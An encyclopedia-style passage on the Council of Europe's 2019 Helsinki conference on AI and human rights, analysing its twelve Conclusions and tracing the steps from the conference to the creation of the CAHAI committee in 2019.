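# The 2019 Helsinki conference "Governing the Game Changer" and the Council of Europe's path to an AI treaty

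## The conference and what was argued there

"Governing the Game Changer" was a conference on the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe and the Finnish government held it in Helsinki on 26 and 27 February 2019, and it ended with a twelve-point text, the Conclusions. Within seven months the Council of Europe had set up a committee to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. In May 2024 it adopted a treaty on the same subject, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. At the time of the conference, nobody had yet decided that there should be a treaty. The main dispute was whether AI needed binding rules at all or whether codes of ethics would be enough.

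### The Council of Europe and how it makes rules

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It is older than the European Union and separate from it. In 2019 it had 47 member states with about 830 million inhabitants. It has had 46 members since it expelled Russia in 2022. Every member is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that lets individuals and states bring complaints against a government to the European Court of Human Rights, also in Strasbourg.

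The Council of Europe's decisions are made by the Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' foreign ministers. The ministers hold one session a year. Permanent representatives, diplomats known as the Ministers' Deputies, stand in for them at the weekly meetings, according to *Presidency of the Council of Europe* (2023), a Liechtenstein government page on europarat.li. The Council also has a Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of delegations from the national parliaments and can only make recommendations. Secretary General Thorbjørn Jagland, a former Norwegian prime minister, headed the Secretariat at the time.

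The chair of the Committee passes to another state every May and November, in English alphabetical order, according to the Council of Europe's *About the Committee of Ministers*. The Council of Europe describes the president's role as guiding discussions and putting proposals to the vote in a neutral way. The president's government also announces priorities at the start of its term and can host events related to them. Finland took over from Croatia on 21 November 2018. Finland's foreign minister, Timo Soini, noted in *Speech by Minister Soini at the Hand over ceremony* (2018) that a state's turn comes only about every twenty years.

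Finland took over the presidency of the Committee of Ministers when the Council of Europe was, by the Finnish government's own account, "in deep political, economic and institutional crisis" (Council of Europe, *Stocktaking of the Finnish Presidency of the Committee of Ministers*, 2019). Finland put much of its effort into getting the Committee and the Parliamentary Assembly to work out a common response to member states that break their obligations. Its three official priorities did not name AI, and the conference came under the heading of human rights and the rule of law. But the conference was planned before the term began, and the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland had already announced its dates in *Finland to start its Presidency of the Council of Europe* (2018).

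The Council of Europe makes treaties, or binding instruments, and soft law. A committee of experts drafts a treaty, and the Committee of Ministers then adopts it and opens it for signature. The treaty binds the states that ratify it. The experts usually also write an explanatory report, which can help states apply the treaty but, according to the Council of Europe's *About Treaties*, does not give an authoritative interpretation of it. A treaty's title makes little difference to its force. The conventions, agreements, charters and framework conventions in the Council of Europe's treaty series are all treaties in international law. The word "framework" usually means that the text sets out general duties and leaves each state some choice of means. Soft law consists of recommendations, guidelines, declarations and codes, which guide states or companies without binding them.

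In his opening speech in Helsinki, *High level Conference* (2019), Jagland cited three earlier treaties as precedents: Convention 108 on data protection; the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, whose protocols include a ban on human cloning; and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. In each case, the Council of Europe had responded to a new technology with binding law.

### What it had done on AI by February 2019

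On AI, by contrast, the Council of Europe had so far produced soft law and studies. An expert study from December 2017 covered the human rights aspects of algorithms and possible regulation. EuroDIG's *Emerging technologies and human rights* (2019), a session page from a European internet governance forum, lists the study as further reading.

On 4 December 2018, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body that deals with how courts work, adopted an ethical charter on the use of AI in judicial systems. Jagland called it the first international charter of its kind. It has five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency together with impartiality and intellectual integrity, and user control. CEPEJ also recommended that developers build ethics in at the design stage, as Planète Robots reported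 in *Une charte éthique de l'I.A. dans les systèmes judiciaires* (2019). The charter is not a treaty and is not binding.

On 13 February 2019, two weeks before the conference, the Ministers' Deputies adopted a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. In it, they encouraged member states to address the threat from machine learning tools that can steer people's economic, social and political behaviour. The Council of Europe had also issued guidelines on AI and data protection. A recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, with specific guidance for governments, was still in draft.

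### Two days at Finlandia Hall

Finland's foreign and justice ministries and the Council of Europe organised the conference, which was held at Finlandia Hall in Helsinki. Five days beforehand, the Council of Europe (2019) announced that over 300 experts from governments, international organisations, companies, universities, civil society and the media would attend. The Council of Europe's *Helsinki Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, a news item from the opening day, puts attendance at about 400. The Finnish foreign ministry reported about the same number, compared with the 300 expected.

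Soini, Jagland and the French justice minister, Nicole Belloubet, opened the first day. Three speakers then introduced the subject: Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath; Dunja Mijatović, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights; and David Kaye, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression. Finland's justice minister, Antti Häkkänen, and the President of the Parliamentary Assembly, Liliane Maury Pasquier, opened the second day. Each of the three panels covered one of the Council of Europe's founding values. The panels on human rights and democracy met on the first day, and the panel on the rule of law met on the second. The line-up below comes from *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), a Council of Europe brochure that the organisers printed in April.

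| Panel | Moderator | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human rights | Karen Yeung, University of Birmingham | Michael O'Flaherty (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights); Tamar Kaldani (data protection commissioner, Georgia); Aidan White (Ethical Journalism Network); Nani Jansen Reventlow (Digital Freedom Fund); Oliver Süme (eco, an internet industry association) |
| AI and democracy | Damian Tambini, London School of Economics | Moez Chakchouk (UNESCO); Christian Ahlund (European Commission against Racism and Intolerance); Wolfram von Heynitz (German Federal Foreign Office); Lorena Jaume-Palasí (Ethical Tech Society); Frederike Kaltheuner (Privacy International); Pekka Ala-Pietilä (chair of the EU's expert group on AI) |
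| AI and the rule of law | Jean Lassègue, French Centre for Scientific Research | Tiina Astola (European Commission); Paul Mahoney (once a judge at the Strasbourg court); Georg Stawa (past president of CEPEJ); Clara Neppel (IEEE, an engineers' association); Tuomas Pöysti (Chancellor of Justice, Finland); Tõnis Saar (Estonian Ministry of Justice) |

Süme was the only one of the seventeen who represented a trade association. Most of the rest were officials, lawyers, regulators and campaigners, so any summary of what "the speakers" thought about regulation mainly reflects the views of those groups.

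Much less is on record about the panels than about the set speeches. The brochure directs readers to a full report on the Council of Europe's conference website, *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), but the report was not there in July 2026. Some remarks survive elsewhere. Yeung warned that technology increasingly makes it possible to infer what a person is thinking, which in her view affects the capacity for self-determination. Tambini spoke of "something of a democratic emergency", referring to bots, fake profiles and the way social media algorithms narrow people's choices. White called for an independent international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change, according to a participant's post in the Ethical Journalism Network's *Impacts of artificial intelligence development on human rights* (2019).

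Companies and public bodies presented their work at an exhibition, "AI in Action", which John Frank, Microsoft's vice president for EU government affairs, opened on the first afternoon. Exhibitors had stands, and some gave talks of about ten minutes. The Finnish Ministry of Justice presented ANOPPI, a project to remove personal data from court decisions with language technology so that the courts can publish more of them. That morning, Belloubet had described the same problem in France, where a 2016 law provides for putting all public judgments online, but the state must first hide anything that could identify the people in them. The Council of Europe's *AI in Action* also lists two Finnish start-ups selling ways to document how an AI system was developed, and Pravoved.ru, a Russian company that said its "robot-lawyer" had helped 8,000 people. In more critical presentations, AlgorithmWatch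 and the University of Helsinki discussed blind spots in automated decisions by public authorities, and CEPEJ tried to distinguish the real use of AI in European courts from talk of robot judges.

### Codes of ethics or binding rules

Jagland raised the idea of a treaty within the first hour. After going through the organisation's conventions and its soft law on AI, he told the audience that more had to be done because new problems were appearing in biomedicine, elections and counter-terrorism. He wanted a strategy with binding and non-binding parts, including "the possibility of a binding Framework Convention", to keep the design, development and use of AI in line with European standards. He was careful to mention a treaty only as a possibility, gave no hint of its contents and asked those present for ideas. Still, a Secretary General has few better occasions to suggest a treaty than one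 where the chairman of the Committee of Ministers is on the same platform.

The other two opening speakers did not take it up. In *Ulkoministeri Soinin puhe tekoälyseminaarissa* ("Foreign Minister Soini's speech at the AI seminar"), Soini complained that earlier conferences had treated AI mainly as technology and neglected human rights. He said the rights and obligations people have offline must also apply online. He spoke of the Council of Europe setting an example but did not say how. Belloubet did argue for legislation, though narrower, and her proposals are best read alongside Kaye's.

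A French-language article that the Council of Europe put online in 2019 plainly states the suspicion that AI ethics displaces enforceable rules. It argues that governments expect growth from AI and the digital industry expects profits, so neither wants heavy regulation to slow research and investment. They acknowledge warnings about the effects on people but treat them purely as a matter of ethics, which deters serious thought about binding rules with sanctions. On this view, even an entirely sound code of ethics can do harm, because it takes the place of something enforceable. Brett Solomon, of the digital rights group Access Now, made a related point on the first day of the conference, writing that ethics matter but human rights are universal and can be enforced.

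Mijatović also began with enforcement. In a speech that the Council of Europe published as *Artificial intelligence and human rights* (2019), she said that she could take the state to court if a state official harmed her, but that she could not sue an algorithm.

One came from Estonia, which she had visited in June 2018. After a reform of support for people with reduced capacity for work, the authorities used algorithms to automatically re-assess each person's level of incapacity. Non-governmental organisations told her that the data in the e-health platform were incomplete and that too few people were interviewed in person. Some people with disabilities, including older people, reportedly lost their benefits as a result.

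The other was Parcoursup, the online service through which French school leavers have applied to universities and colleges since 2018. Applicants complained to the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, that the algorithms discriminated against pupils from certain schools. In two decisions of January 2019, the Defender identified applicants' place of residence and school as potentially discriminatory criteria. He recommended that the minister publish all information on how applications are processed and assessed, including by algorithm, and that students with disabilities get specific support.

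Mijatović said these cases showed that ombudsmen, equality bodies and national human rights institutions have a large role to play, and that the people who suffer most from automated decisions are often those who were already vulnerable. She added that secrecy about how a system operates makes it hard to correct the design or hold anyone to account. The cases are modest evidence, since the Estonian one rests on reports from campaigners and in the French one the Defender spoke only of potential discrimination. They also fit her opening line imperfectly, because a public authority ran the system in both, so there was a state to complain against. The people affected did not know how the decision had been made. The cases also don't settle whether new law was necessary. The French Defender acted without any statute on AI, which suggests that existing institutions could address the problem, but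 he issued only recommendations. Mijatović herself concluded that "injecting ethics" into AI systems was not enough, that the existing human rights framework must apply to both public bodies and companies, and that governments must answer for companies' compliance.

Kaye said in *AI and human rights at the Council of Europe* (2019) that codes of ethics could be a valuable addition to legally binding human rights obligations, but "not a substitute for" them. He added that self-regulation by companies would not be tolerable for long on its own. His reasons concerned what people see online. Editors and advertisers have always tried to shape opinion, but when companies or state-run enterprises use opaque automated systems to choose what a person reads, that person may lose some of the capacity to form an opinion at all, and cannot tell that it is happening. Kaye therefore wanted people to know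 when an algorithm has taken part in a decision about them, even if a human being signed it off, and to be able to learn the logic behind it. He also wanted the company responsible to remedy the harm. He thought courts and other independent institutions should have a part in this, and that governments had so far failed to give them one.

Kaye warned against heavy-handed regulation that leads to censorship. His examples came from the European Union: the pressure on platforms to remove terrorist content and hate speech immediately, and Article 13 of the draft Copyright Directive, which he expected to bring in upload filters, software that blocks material before anyone can see it. Belloubet's speech, the French Ministry of Justice's *Maîtriser les règles du jeu* (2019), describes a French act of December 2018 against disinformation during elections. The act requires large platforms to disclose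 who pays for sponsored political content and allows a judge to order the removal of false and deliberately mass-distributed claims within 48 hours. For hate speech, she suggested requiring removal within 24 hours, presumably with the help of AI, with high fines for failing to comply. She thought national law was insufficient and welcomed the Council of Europe's work on a legal framework for disinformation during election campaigns. Kaye considered fast automated removal itself a threat to human rights. Both wanted binding rules but disagreed about what the rules should require, and a treaty on AI would have had to accommodate both views.

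Häkkänen was furthest from supporting new law. He argued that the current legal framework, self-regulation and ethical guidelines had to keep technology in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, though in future "there may also be new areas where legislators must be ready to act". According to the Ministry of Justice of Finland's press release on the speech, *Minister of Justice Häkkänen* (2019), he praised the global standard that Europe had set for privacy and data protection. That standard rests on binding law, which makes it an odd example for someone cautious about new legislation. O'Flaherty took a similar position in one respect, wanting AI "streamlined" into the existing human rights systems, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *AI Conference at Finlandia Hall gathered nearly 400 participants*.

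None of these speakers thought ethics alone was enough. Häkkänen named existing law before guidelines, and the binding commitments Kaye had in mind were largely ones that European states had already made, in the European Convention on Human Rights and the United Nations covenant on civil and political rights. The speakers disagreed about whether existing norms gave adequate protection or needed changing, a question Finland's Ministry of Justice and Ministry for Foreign Affairs had raised before the conference in *Ethical questions on AI under discussion in Helsinki* (2019). Jagland and Häkkänen leaned opposite ways, while Kaye and Mijatović, who were the most critical of the ethical approach, did not ask for a new treaty. Markku Suksi, the Finnish law professor who moderated the final session, favoured regulation. He argued that lawmakers cannot regulate AI as a phenomenon, but can and must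 regulate its procedures, its consequences and liability for it, in a way that enables as well as limits. Some of the demand for binding rules seems to have come from business, since the Council of Europe director Jan Kleijssen, in his closing remarks, *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), counted industry representatives among those who wanted them.

In April the organisers published a one-page summary of "core points" in the brochure. They wrote that speakers who brought up soft law and ethics were "highly sceptical" of relying on them to replace hard law, though many thought them useful as a complement. Several speakers cited Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, as proof that regulators need real powers and that societies notice such problems late. Others argued that accountability rules must be possible for AI because they exist in other complicated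 fields. The organisers also recorded that speakers were broadly positive about the technology's future.

The sentence on soft law describes Kaye and Mijatović accurately. It fits Häkkänen less well, and his more relaxed view is quoted two pages later. The brochure came from the Council of Europe's own information society department, which was hardly neutral, since the organisation's Secretary General had just raised the idea of a treaty. The department's emphasis had also shifted since February. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of Europe's news item from the closing day, gave the conference's "key message" as the need for more research, understanding, trust, transparency and cooperation, and did not address whether soft law was enough.

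## What the twelve Conclusions say

The Conclusions fill two pages, with a short preamble followed by twelve numbered points. The preamble credits machine learning with "enormous efficiency gains" and mentions its "possible misuse" and its implications for equality and fairness. The Council of Europe published the Conclusions as "guidance for the way forward", "inspired by" the conference's debate. The wording is cautious, since a text can be inspired by a debate without recording what the participants agreed.

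### Who wrote them and whether anyone voted

The Council of Europe's programme set aside 45 minutes on the second day, from 11.30 to 12.15, for "tying it all together" and adopting the Conclusions. In that time, Yeung, Tambini and the third moderator, Lassègue, were also to report on their panels, and Suksi was to lead a discussion of the principles on which regulation should rest. That left almost no time to debate or amend the twelve points.

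The finished text was out on the same day as this discussion, so somebody had almost certainly drafted most of it beforehand. The programme, however, says the conclusions "will be compiled into a document", as if the writing would come afterwards. A sentence in the Council of Europe's brochure also suggests an earlier draft. It quotes Häkkänen, who opened the second day at nine, as wanting technological progress to occur "in line with principles of human rights, democracy and the rule of law", and nearly the same words appear in point 11. Either he had seen a draft or the drafters borrowed from him within hours. Both are plausible, since his ministry was one of the organisers.

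The programme, the brochure and the news item do not name a drafter of the Conclusions. The Council of Europe's speakers page lists Joe McNamee as conference rapporteur, the person who normally writes up an event of this kind. McNamee, a consultant, was also helping to draft the recommendation on algorithmic systems for a Council of Europe expert committee on which Yeung sat. Kleijssen later thanked that committee for its contribution to the conference, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2019). A conference video on the Council of Europe's website is titled "Conference Conclusions by Aeva Aittoniemi and Patrick Penninckx". Penninckx headed the Information Society Department, which co-organised the event, but the title may mean only that he and Aittoniemi presented the text. McNamee and the department are the most likely authors, but the evidence is circumstantial.

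There is no sign of a vote either, and it is unclear who would have been entitled to vote, since many attendees came from companies, universities and campaign groups. "Adoption" may have meant only that nobody in the hall objected.

The Conclusions have no legal force. The participants could not commit their governments, and the Committee of Ministers had not approved the text. The speakers page lists it under a different name, "Conference Declaration". In June, the Council of Europe's steering committee on media and the information society had the Conclusions on its agenda, but only to "take note" of information about them, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Annotated Agenda* (2019). Most items on that agenda have the same wording, but it does show that the committee had nothing to decide. In his closing remarks, published by the Council of Europe, Kleijssen said the Conclusions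 would guide the ministers' meeting in May and encouraged participants to use them in their own organisations.

### Addressees and verbs

A "must" in such a text therefore expresses urgency but does not create a duty. The verbs still show what the drafters were prepared to insist on.

| Point | Subject | Addressee | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law | Governments | AI "must" be at the top of their agendas |
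| 2 | Economic benefits and democratic values | None | A statement, with no instruction |
| 3 | Cooperation and shared practice | All states and stakeholder groups | "Are required to" |
| 4 | Human-centric development and assessment | None | "Should" |
| 5 | Independent research | None | "It is important" |
| 6 | Supervision and democratic oversight | None | "Must" |
| 7 | Public awareness, skills and trust | None | "Must" |
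| 8 | Preventing rights violations and discrimination | "All actors" | "Requires"; "are necessary" |
| 9 | Risk assessment, human review, remedies, transparency | None | "Must" for risk assessment and remedies; "should" for human review; "crucial" for transparency |
| 10 | Courts and law-making | None | "Must" for human control of the law; "should not" for harm to equality |
| 11 | Existing international instruments | None | "Must" |
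| 12 | Research and future work | All relevant stakeholders; the Council of Europe | "Should" |

Six of the points use the word "must", but only point 1 makes clear who has to act. The other five require something to be in place or to happen but leave unclear who is responsible. The Council of Europe is the only organisation given tasks of its own, and these are worded with "should". The word "company" does not appear.

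### Democratic values, research and oversight (points 1 to 7)

The first three points explain why governments should care about AI. It affects rights, democracy and the rule of law for better and worse (point 1), and it affects all of human life everywhere, so coordination among states and other groups is "required" (point 3). "Required" is a strong word for this coordination, which is mainly sharing information and good practice and developing "synergies".

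The Conclusions state in point 2 that growth and innovation are rooted in the shared values of democratic societies, and that AI's economic benefits "cannot be realised without duly respecting these values". This is doubtful as a statement of fact, since undemocratic states also profit from AI. It makes more sense as a reply to governments and companies that think protecting rights slows growth.

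The Council of Europe's own news item of 27 February misstated point 2, saying that the benefits depend on respect for AI's own potential for growth and innovation. The mistake probably came from reading "these values" as a reference to the opening of point 2, which mentions that potential. The resulting claim is circular and omits democratic values. The item also garbled point 11, so that AI itself "must be compiled with". A second summary, on the Council of Europe's freedom of expression website, has both points right. Media Rights Agenda's *Helsinki conference Presents Guidance to Ensure Artificial Intelligence Benefits All* repeats both of the news item's errors, including "compiled", calls the text a communiqué and dates the conference to 2018.

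Points 4 and 5 recommend assessing whether AI is appropriate in a given context, and what its benefits and risks are, throughout the "life-cycle of development". They also recommend investing in independent research across disciplines into AI's effects "in concrete contexts". Developers would presumably make the assessments, but the Conclusions do not specify who should pay for the research.

Point 6 states in one sentence that effective supervisory mechanisms and democratic oversight structures for the design, development and deployment of AI must be in place. This could mean a new regulator, or more work for data protection authorities, courts and parliaments. Point 6 doesn't mention existing bodies, although the organisers recorded a view in the brochure that national regulators and the Council of Europe's monitoring bodies should all play their role "to the full". Kleijssen wanted oversight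 bodies to have "strong mandates and enforcement capacities", but Point 6 doesn't mention these either.

Under point 7, the public needs independent information, open debate and new skills, and "due public trust" in AI applications must grow. The word "due" matters because without it the point would read like a call for public relations.

### A benefits decision under points 4, 8 and 9

Suppose a social security agency buys software that uses medical records to reassess disability benefits, much as in the Estonian case Mijatović described. A man with a back injury has been seeing a private physiotherapist, whose notes never reached the database. The software rates him fit for work, and the agency stops his benefit.

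Under point 4, the agency and its supplier should have asked during development whether records alone are a suitable basis for judging incapacity. A serious assessment would probably have revealed the problem of missing notes. The assessment should be "transparent and accountable", so somebody outside the project should be able to read it and somebody should be responsible for it. But the point does not specify whether the agency or the supplier carries out the assessment, or what happens if the risks outweigh the benefits. A supplier could arguably satisfy the wording by assessing its own product and finding it appropriate.

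Point 8 calls for particular attention to vulnerable groups, which clearly include people with disabilities, and for effective mechanisms to "thwart discrimination, inequality and bias". One such mechanism would be comparing how often the software wrongly cuts off people with different conditions. Suppose it makes more mistakes about people with mental illness because their records are thinner, although nobody programmed it to treat them differently. Point 8 probably covers this, since it lists inequality and bias alongside discrimination. But it doesn't specify how to measure bias or how large a difference an agency may tolerate.

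Point 9 is the most detailed of the twelve and the closest to legislation. The software must undergo a risk assessment "in line with applicable principles", which the Conclusions do not list. All automated processes should also be "scrutinisable to a human reviewer". An official who opened the man's file should be able to see that his rating rested on incomplete records. This requirement concerns design, so it does not oblige the agency to have anyone open the file and does not entitle the man to ask for a review.

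The Conclusions offer him more on remedies. They say remedies must be in place wherever people allege human rights violations, so he would not have to prove his case before getting a hearing. The wording resembles Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to an effective remedy before a national authority, and extends the idea to the private sector. But a mistake about a back injury may not amount to a human rights violation, and he can hardly complain about software he does not know exists. Kaye had argued the day before that people should know when an algorithm was used in a decision about them. Point 9 does not go that far. It describes algorithmic transparency as "crucial" but does not specify who should be able to see how the algorithm works, so an agency that showed the code to an auditor and told the man nothing could claim to have complied.

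### Courts and law-making (point 10)

Under point 10, AI tools "can support trained judges", while the content of the laws and the legal system must remain under human authority. The drafters evidently did not want machines to replace judges, but they did not write that down. If a court let software decide small claims, with a right of appeal to a human judge, one lawyer could argue that humans still governed the system, and another that the software had gone well beyond support. The choice of verbs is also odd. The law "must" remain under human control, but algorithmic calculation merely "should not" compromise equality before the law, even though the European Convention already largely protects that equality through its ban on discrimination.

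### Existing treaties and "further measures" (points 11 and 12)

Under point 11, existing international instruments apply whatever changes AI brings, and "must be complied with". The two it names are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is a United Nations General Assembly declaration and not a treaty, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds only states. Point 11 is the firmest of the twelve in law and also the least new, because it restates a duty that every member state already had. It does not settle what a company owes to the people its software affects.

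The second sentence of point 11 addresses the conference's main dispute, over codes of ethics and binding rules, by describing ethical guidelines and self-regulation as "additional tools". Häkkänen had put existing law, self-regulation and ethical guidelines side by side, and according to Finland's Ministry of Justice, he said that self-regulation "is also needed". Point 11 puts the law first, which is closer to Kaye's position, but it omits his warning that codes are no substitute for binding commitments. Both men could have accepted the sentence, which may explain its wording.

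Point 12 lists the Council of Europe's tasks. The organisation should continue to develop recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct for particular sectors, all of which are soft law. It should monitor AI's impact on the foundations of democratic societies and identify possible gaps in the "applicability and enforceability" of existing rules. "On this basis", it should assess the need for further measures.

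A gap in applicability means that no rule covers a case, while a gap in enforceability means that a rule covers it but the person affected cannot use it. A benefits claimant who suspects discrimination but cannot find out how the software works faces a gap in enforceability. The drafters made any further step depend on the inquiry into these gaps, which could lead to a treaty, another recommendation or nothing. The news item of 27 February omitted the clause on gaps and further measures. In its May review of its presidency, published by the Council of Europe, the Finnish government reproduced the clause almost word for word and gave the other points about a sentence.

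### What is missing

The Conclusions do not define AI. They refer variously to "machine learning tools", "AI tools", "automated processes" and "algorithmic calculation". If the benefits agency used a fixed formula instead of machine learning, it could therefore argue that this was not AI and that point 4 did not apply, though the sentence on human reviewers would still cover it. McNamee's expert committee faced the same problem three weeks later and decided that the preamble to its draft recommendation should make clear that the recommendation covered other automated processes as well as machine learning.

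The Conclusions do not rule out any use of AI. In his closing remarks, Kleijssen praised the Council of Europe's ban on human cloning as "a prime example of a red line" for a technology, and he named facial recognition and self-driving cars as issues on which guidance was still to come. The Conclusions mention neither issue. They also do not name privacy, data protection or freedom of expression, although the programme had announced privacy and freedom of expression as subjects of the first panel. The drafters may have thought that the reference to the European Convention covered them. The Conclusions call for "timely" policy responses but set no deadline and no date for reporting back.

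The Conclusions also do not call for a treaty, even though Jagland had raised a binding framework convention on the first morning. Speaking right after the session on the Conclusions, Kleijssen announced three next steps. Two of them, looking for gaps in existing rules and writing more sector-specific guidance, match point 12. The third, exploring the feasibility of "a legal instrument that sets a general framework" for AI, is not in the text. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2019) records that by April he was presenting an assessment of the need for and feasibility of such an instrument as follow-up to the "Helsinki Conclusions". The phrase "further measures" in the Conclusions can be read to include such an assessment, but it does not have to be.

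## How the conference led to CAHAI

Kleijssen's third step, a study of whether a legal instrument on AI was feasible, became official policy within three months of the conference. Jagland put the proposal to the foreign ministers in April, they took it up in May, and in September their Deputies set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to carry out the study. It is less clear how much of this the conference brought about.

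### From February to May

In his closing remarks, Kleijssen said that AI would be "a priority line of work" in the coming years. He promised a "strategic, transversal, multi-stakeholder approach" to all three steps. "Transversal" is the Council of Europe's word for work or rules that apply across fields such as health, policing and elections. Kleijssen was also looking ahead to May, when the ministers were due in Helsinki for their yearly session and the organisation's seventieth anniversary.

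In *Ready for future challenges*, prepared for that session, Jagland (2019) called on governments to set legal standards to protect human rights in the use of AI. He named AI, forced labour and growing inequality as Europe's three immediate challenges. His chapter on AI describes companies that use people's data to predict and shape their behaviour, algorithms that discriminate, and facial recognition that could restrict freedom of assembly. He considered the Council of Europe's studies, declaration and ethical charter important, but wrote that Europe still had "no commonly agreed regulatory framework safeguarding rights".

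Under the heading "Ways forward", Jagland wanted "binding and enforceable rules" with democratic legitimacy, and the broadest possible agreement on them, including with partners outside Europe. But he asked the Committee of Ministers only to explore whether a new legal instrument was feasible, which is Kleijssen's third step in nearly the same words.

The ministers answered on 17 May with *A shared responsibility for democratic security in Europe* (Council of Europe, 2019), a decision on Jagland's report. The decision's second paragraph deals with AI and resembles all three earlier texts.

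| | Conclusions, point 12 (27 February) | Kleijssen (27 February) | Jagland's report (April) | Ministers' decision (17 May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Identify gaps in the "applicability and enforceability" of existing frameworks | Examine existing frameworks and "assess where gaps exist" | No review of gaps proposed | Analyse existing European standards "with a view to identifying gaps" |
| Soft law | "Sector-specific recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct" | Sector-specific recommendations, guidelines and professional codes | "Non-binding frameworks", with no list | "Sector specific recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct" |
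| Anything further | "Assess the need for further measures" | Explore the feasibility of "a legal instrument that sets a general framework" | Explore the feasibility of "a new legal instrument setting a framework" | "Examine the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework; "if required, other instruments" |
| Activities covered | "Development, design and deployment" | "Development, design and deployment" | "Development, design and application" | "Development, design and application" |

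The ministers seem to have combined two texts. Their list of soft law matches point 12 almost word for word, and Jagland's AI chapter has no such list. The legal framework is not in the Conclusions and comes from Kleijssen's third step. It probably reached the ministers through Jagland, since he and they both write "application" where Kleijssen had said "deployment". The sentence on gaps and soft law introduces two instructions, one on AI and one on human trafficking, so it is not about AI alone.

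The ministers also changed the order of work set out in point 12, which put the search for gaps first. They wanted the legal framework examined while the review of gaps continued. They also asked for the framework's "potential elements", which meant outlining its contents before anyone had decided to have one. However, they replaced Jagland's "new legal instrument" with "legal framework", a looser term that could cover a treaty, soft law or both.

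The ministers kept much more of Jagland's proposal on AI than of his proposal on forced labour. On forced labour, he had suggested considering a protocol to the Council of Europe's trafficking convention and listed eleven things it might contain, but the ministers told their Deputies only to examine ways of strengthening action against trafficking.

### Whether the conference caused it

Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019) reports that Kleijssen told the Internet Governance Forum in November 2019 that 47 governments had agreed in May, "following the Helsinki Conference", to start working on legal frameworks for AI. "Following" can mean "because of" or merely "after", and the wording may be the reporter's rather than Kleijssen's. The speakers at his session all agreed that the conference had been important, but they included McNamee, the conference's rapporteur, and Neppel, one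 of its panellists.

There is considerable evidence that the Secretariat wanted a treaty regardless of the conference. Jagland had suggested one before the panels met, and Kleijssen had gone beyond the Conclusions by announcing a feasibility study. In his April report, Jagland reviewed the Council of Europe's work on AI, including the declaration of 13 February, but did not mention the conference held two weeks later. The ministers' decision does not mention it either. In an October information note for the steering committee on human rights, the Secretariat traced CAHAI back only to the May session (Council of Europe, 2019).

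The Parliamentary Assembly had taken up the subject even earlier. In April 2017 it adopted Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. It wanted guidelines under which the people who create, own or manage an AI system would remain responsible for it even when it acted independently. It also proposed common standards for courts that use AI, a right to refuse profiling, and a right for elderly and disabled people to choose human contact over a care robot. The recommendation ends by calling for cooperation with the European Union and UNESCO to ensure "a consistent legal framework" internationally, but it does not ask for a treaty on AI.

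The Committee of Ministers replied that October, in the Council of Europe's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017). It broadly agreed with the Assembly but offered no new instrument. It mostly pointed to work already under way, especially the modernisation of Convention 108, the data protection treaty. As Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Parliamentary Assembly calls for legally binding instrument* reports, the Assembly asked for a legally binding instrument on AI in October 2020, but CAHAI was a year old by then. The Assembly therefore raised the problem before Helsinki but was not the first to propose the treaty.

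Circumstances changed between the cautious reply of October 2017 and the decision of May 2019. The Council of Europe finished modernising Convention 108 in 2018, so the ministers could no longer present it as the coming answer. Jagland, near the end of ten years in office, had made AI one of his last big requests to governments. The conference came at a convenient time for him because it let him suggest a treaty in public, and it produced a text on gaps and soft law that the ministers could reuse. Even that link between the texts is weaker than it looks, because the Secretariat probably helped write both. The conference most likely helped the proposal along, but CAHAI could well have come into being without it.

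### CAHAI's mandate and first meeting

The Deputies created CAHAI on 11 September 2019, at their 1353rd meeting, according to the Council of Europe. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), repeat the ministers' instruction almost word for word and run to the end of 2021. CAHAI was to complete a feasibility study and produce the potential elements of a legal framework, after "broad" consultations, but it had no authority to negotiate a treaty. In its work, it had to take account of existing international law, other organisations' work, gender and the rights of people with disabilities.

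Each member state had one vote. The Deputies asked governments to send people "of the highest possible rank" who knew about digital governance and the legal implications of AI. The European Union, other international organisations and the Council of Europe's observer states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, could attend and speak but not vote. The same applied to national human rights institutions, civil society groups, academics and the internet companies that had partnership agreements with the Council of Europe. Companies and campaigners could therefore argue their case, as they had in Helsinki.

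The Council of Europe budgeted only €113,600 a year for the committee's meetings in 2020 and 2021, along with one and a half staff posts.

CAHAI first met in Strasbourg from 18 to 20 November 2019. Kleijssen and another director, Claudia Luciani, chaired until the members elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, with Peggy Valcke of Belgium as his deputy. The committee heard about the approaches of Britain, France, Germany and Russia, and about existing soft law and treaties. One agenda item read "From soft law and ethical principles to a binding legal framework?", and the meeting left that question open. The Council of Europe's *Abriged meeting report* (2019) records that members wanted "further reflections" on what kind of framework would suit AI. They asked the Bureau, a smaller steering group of members, to begin by mapping risks, opportunities and existing rules. Strojin thanked France, which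 had succeeded Finland in the presidency, for supporting CAHAI's establishment. The report does not mention Finland or the conference, though thanking France may have been ordinary courtesy to the country then holding the presidency.

### The feasibility study

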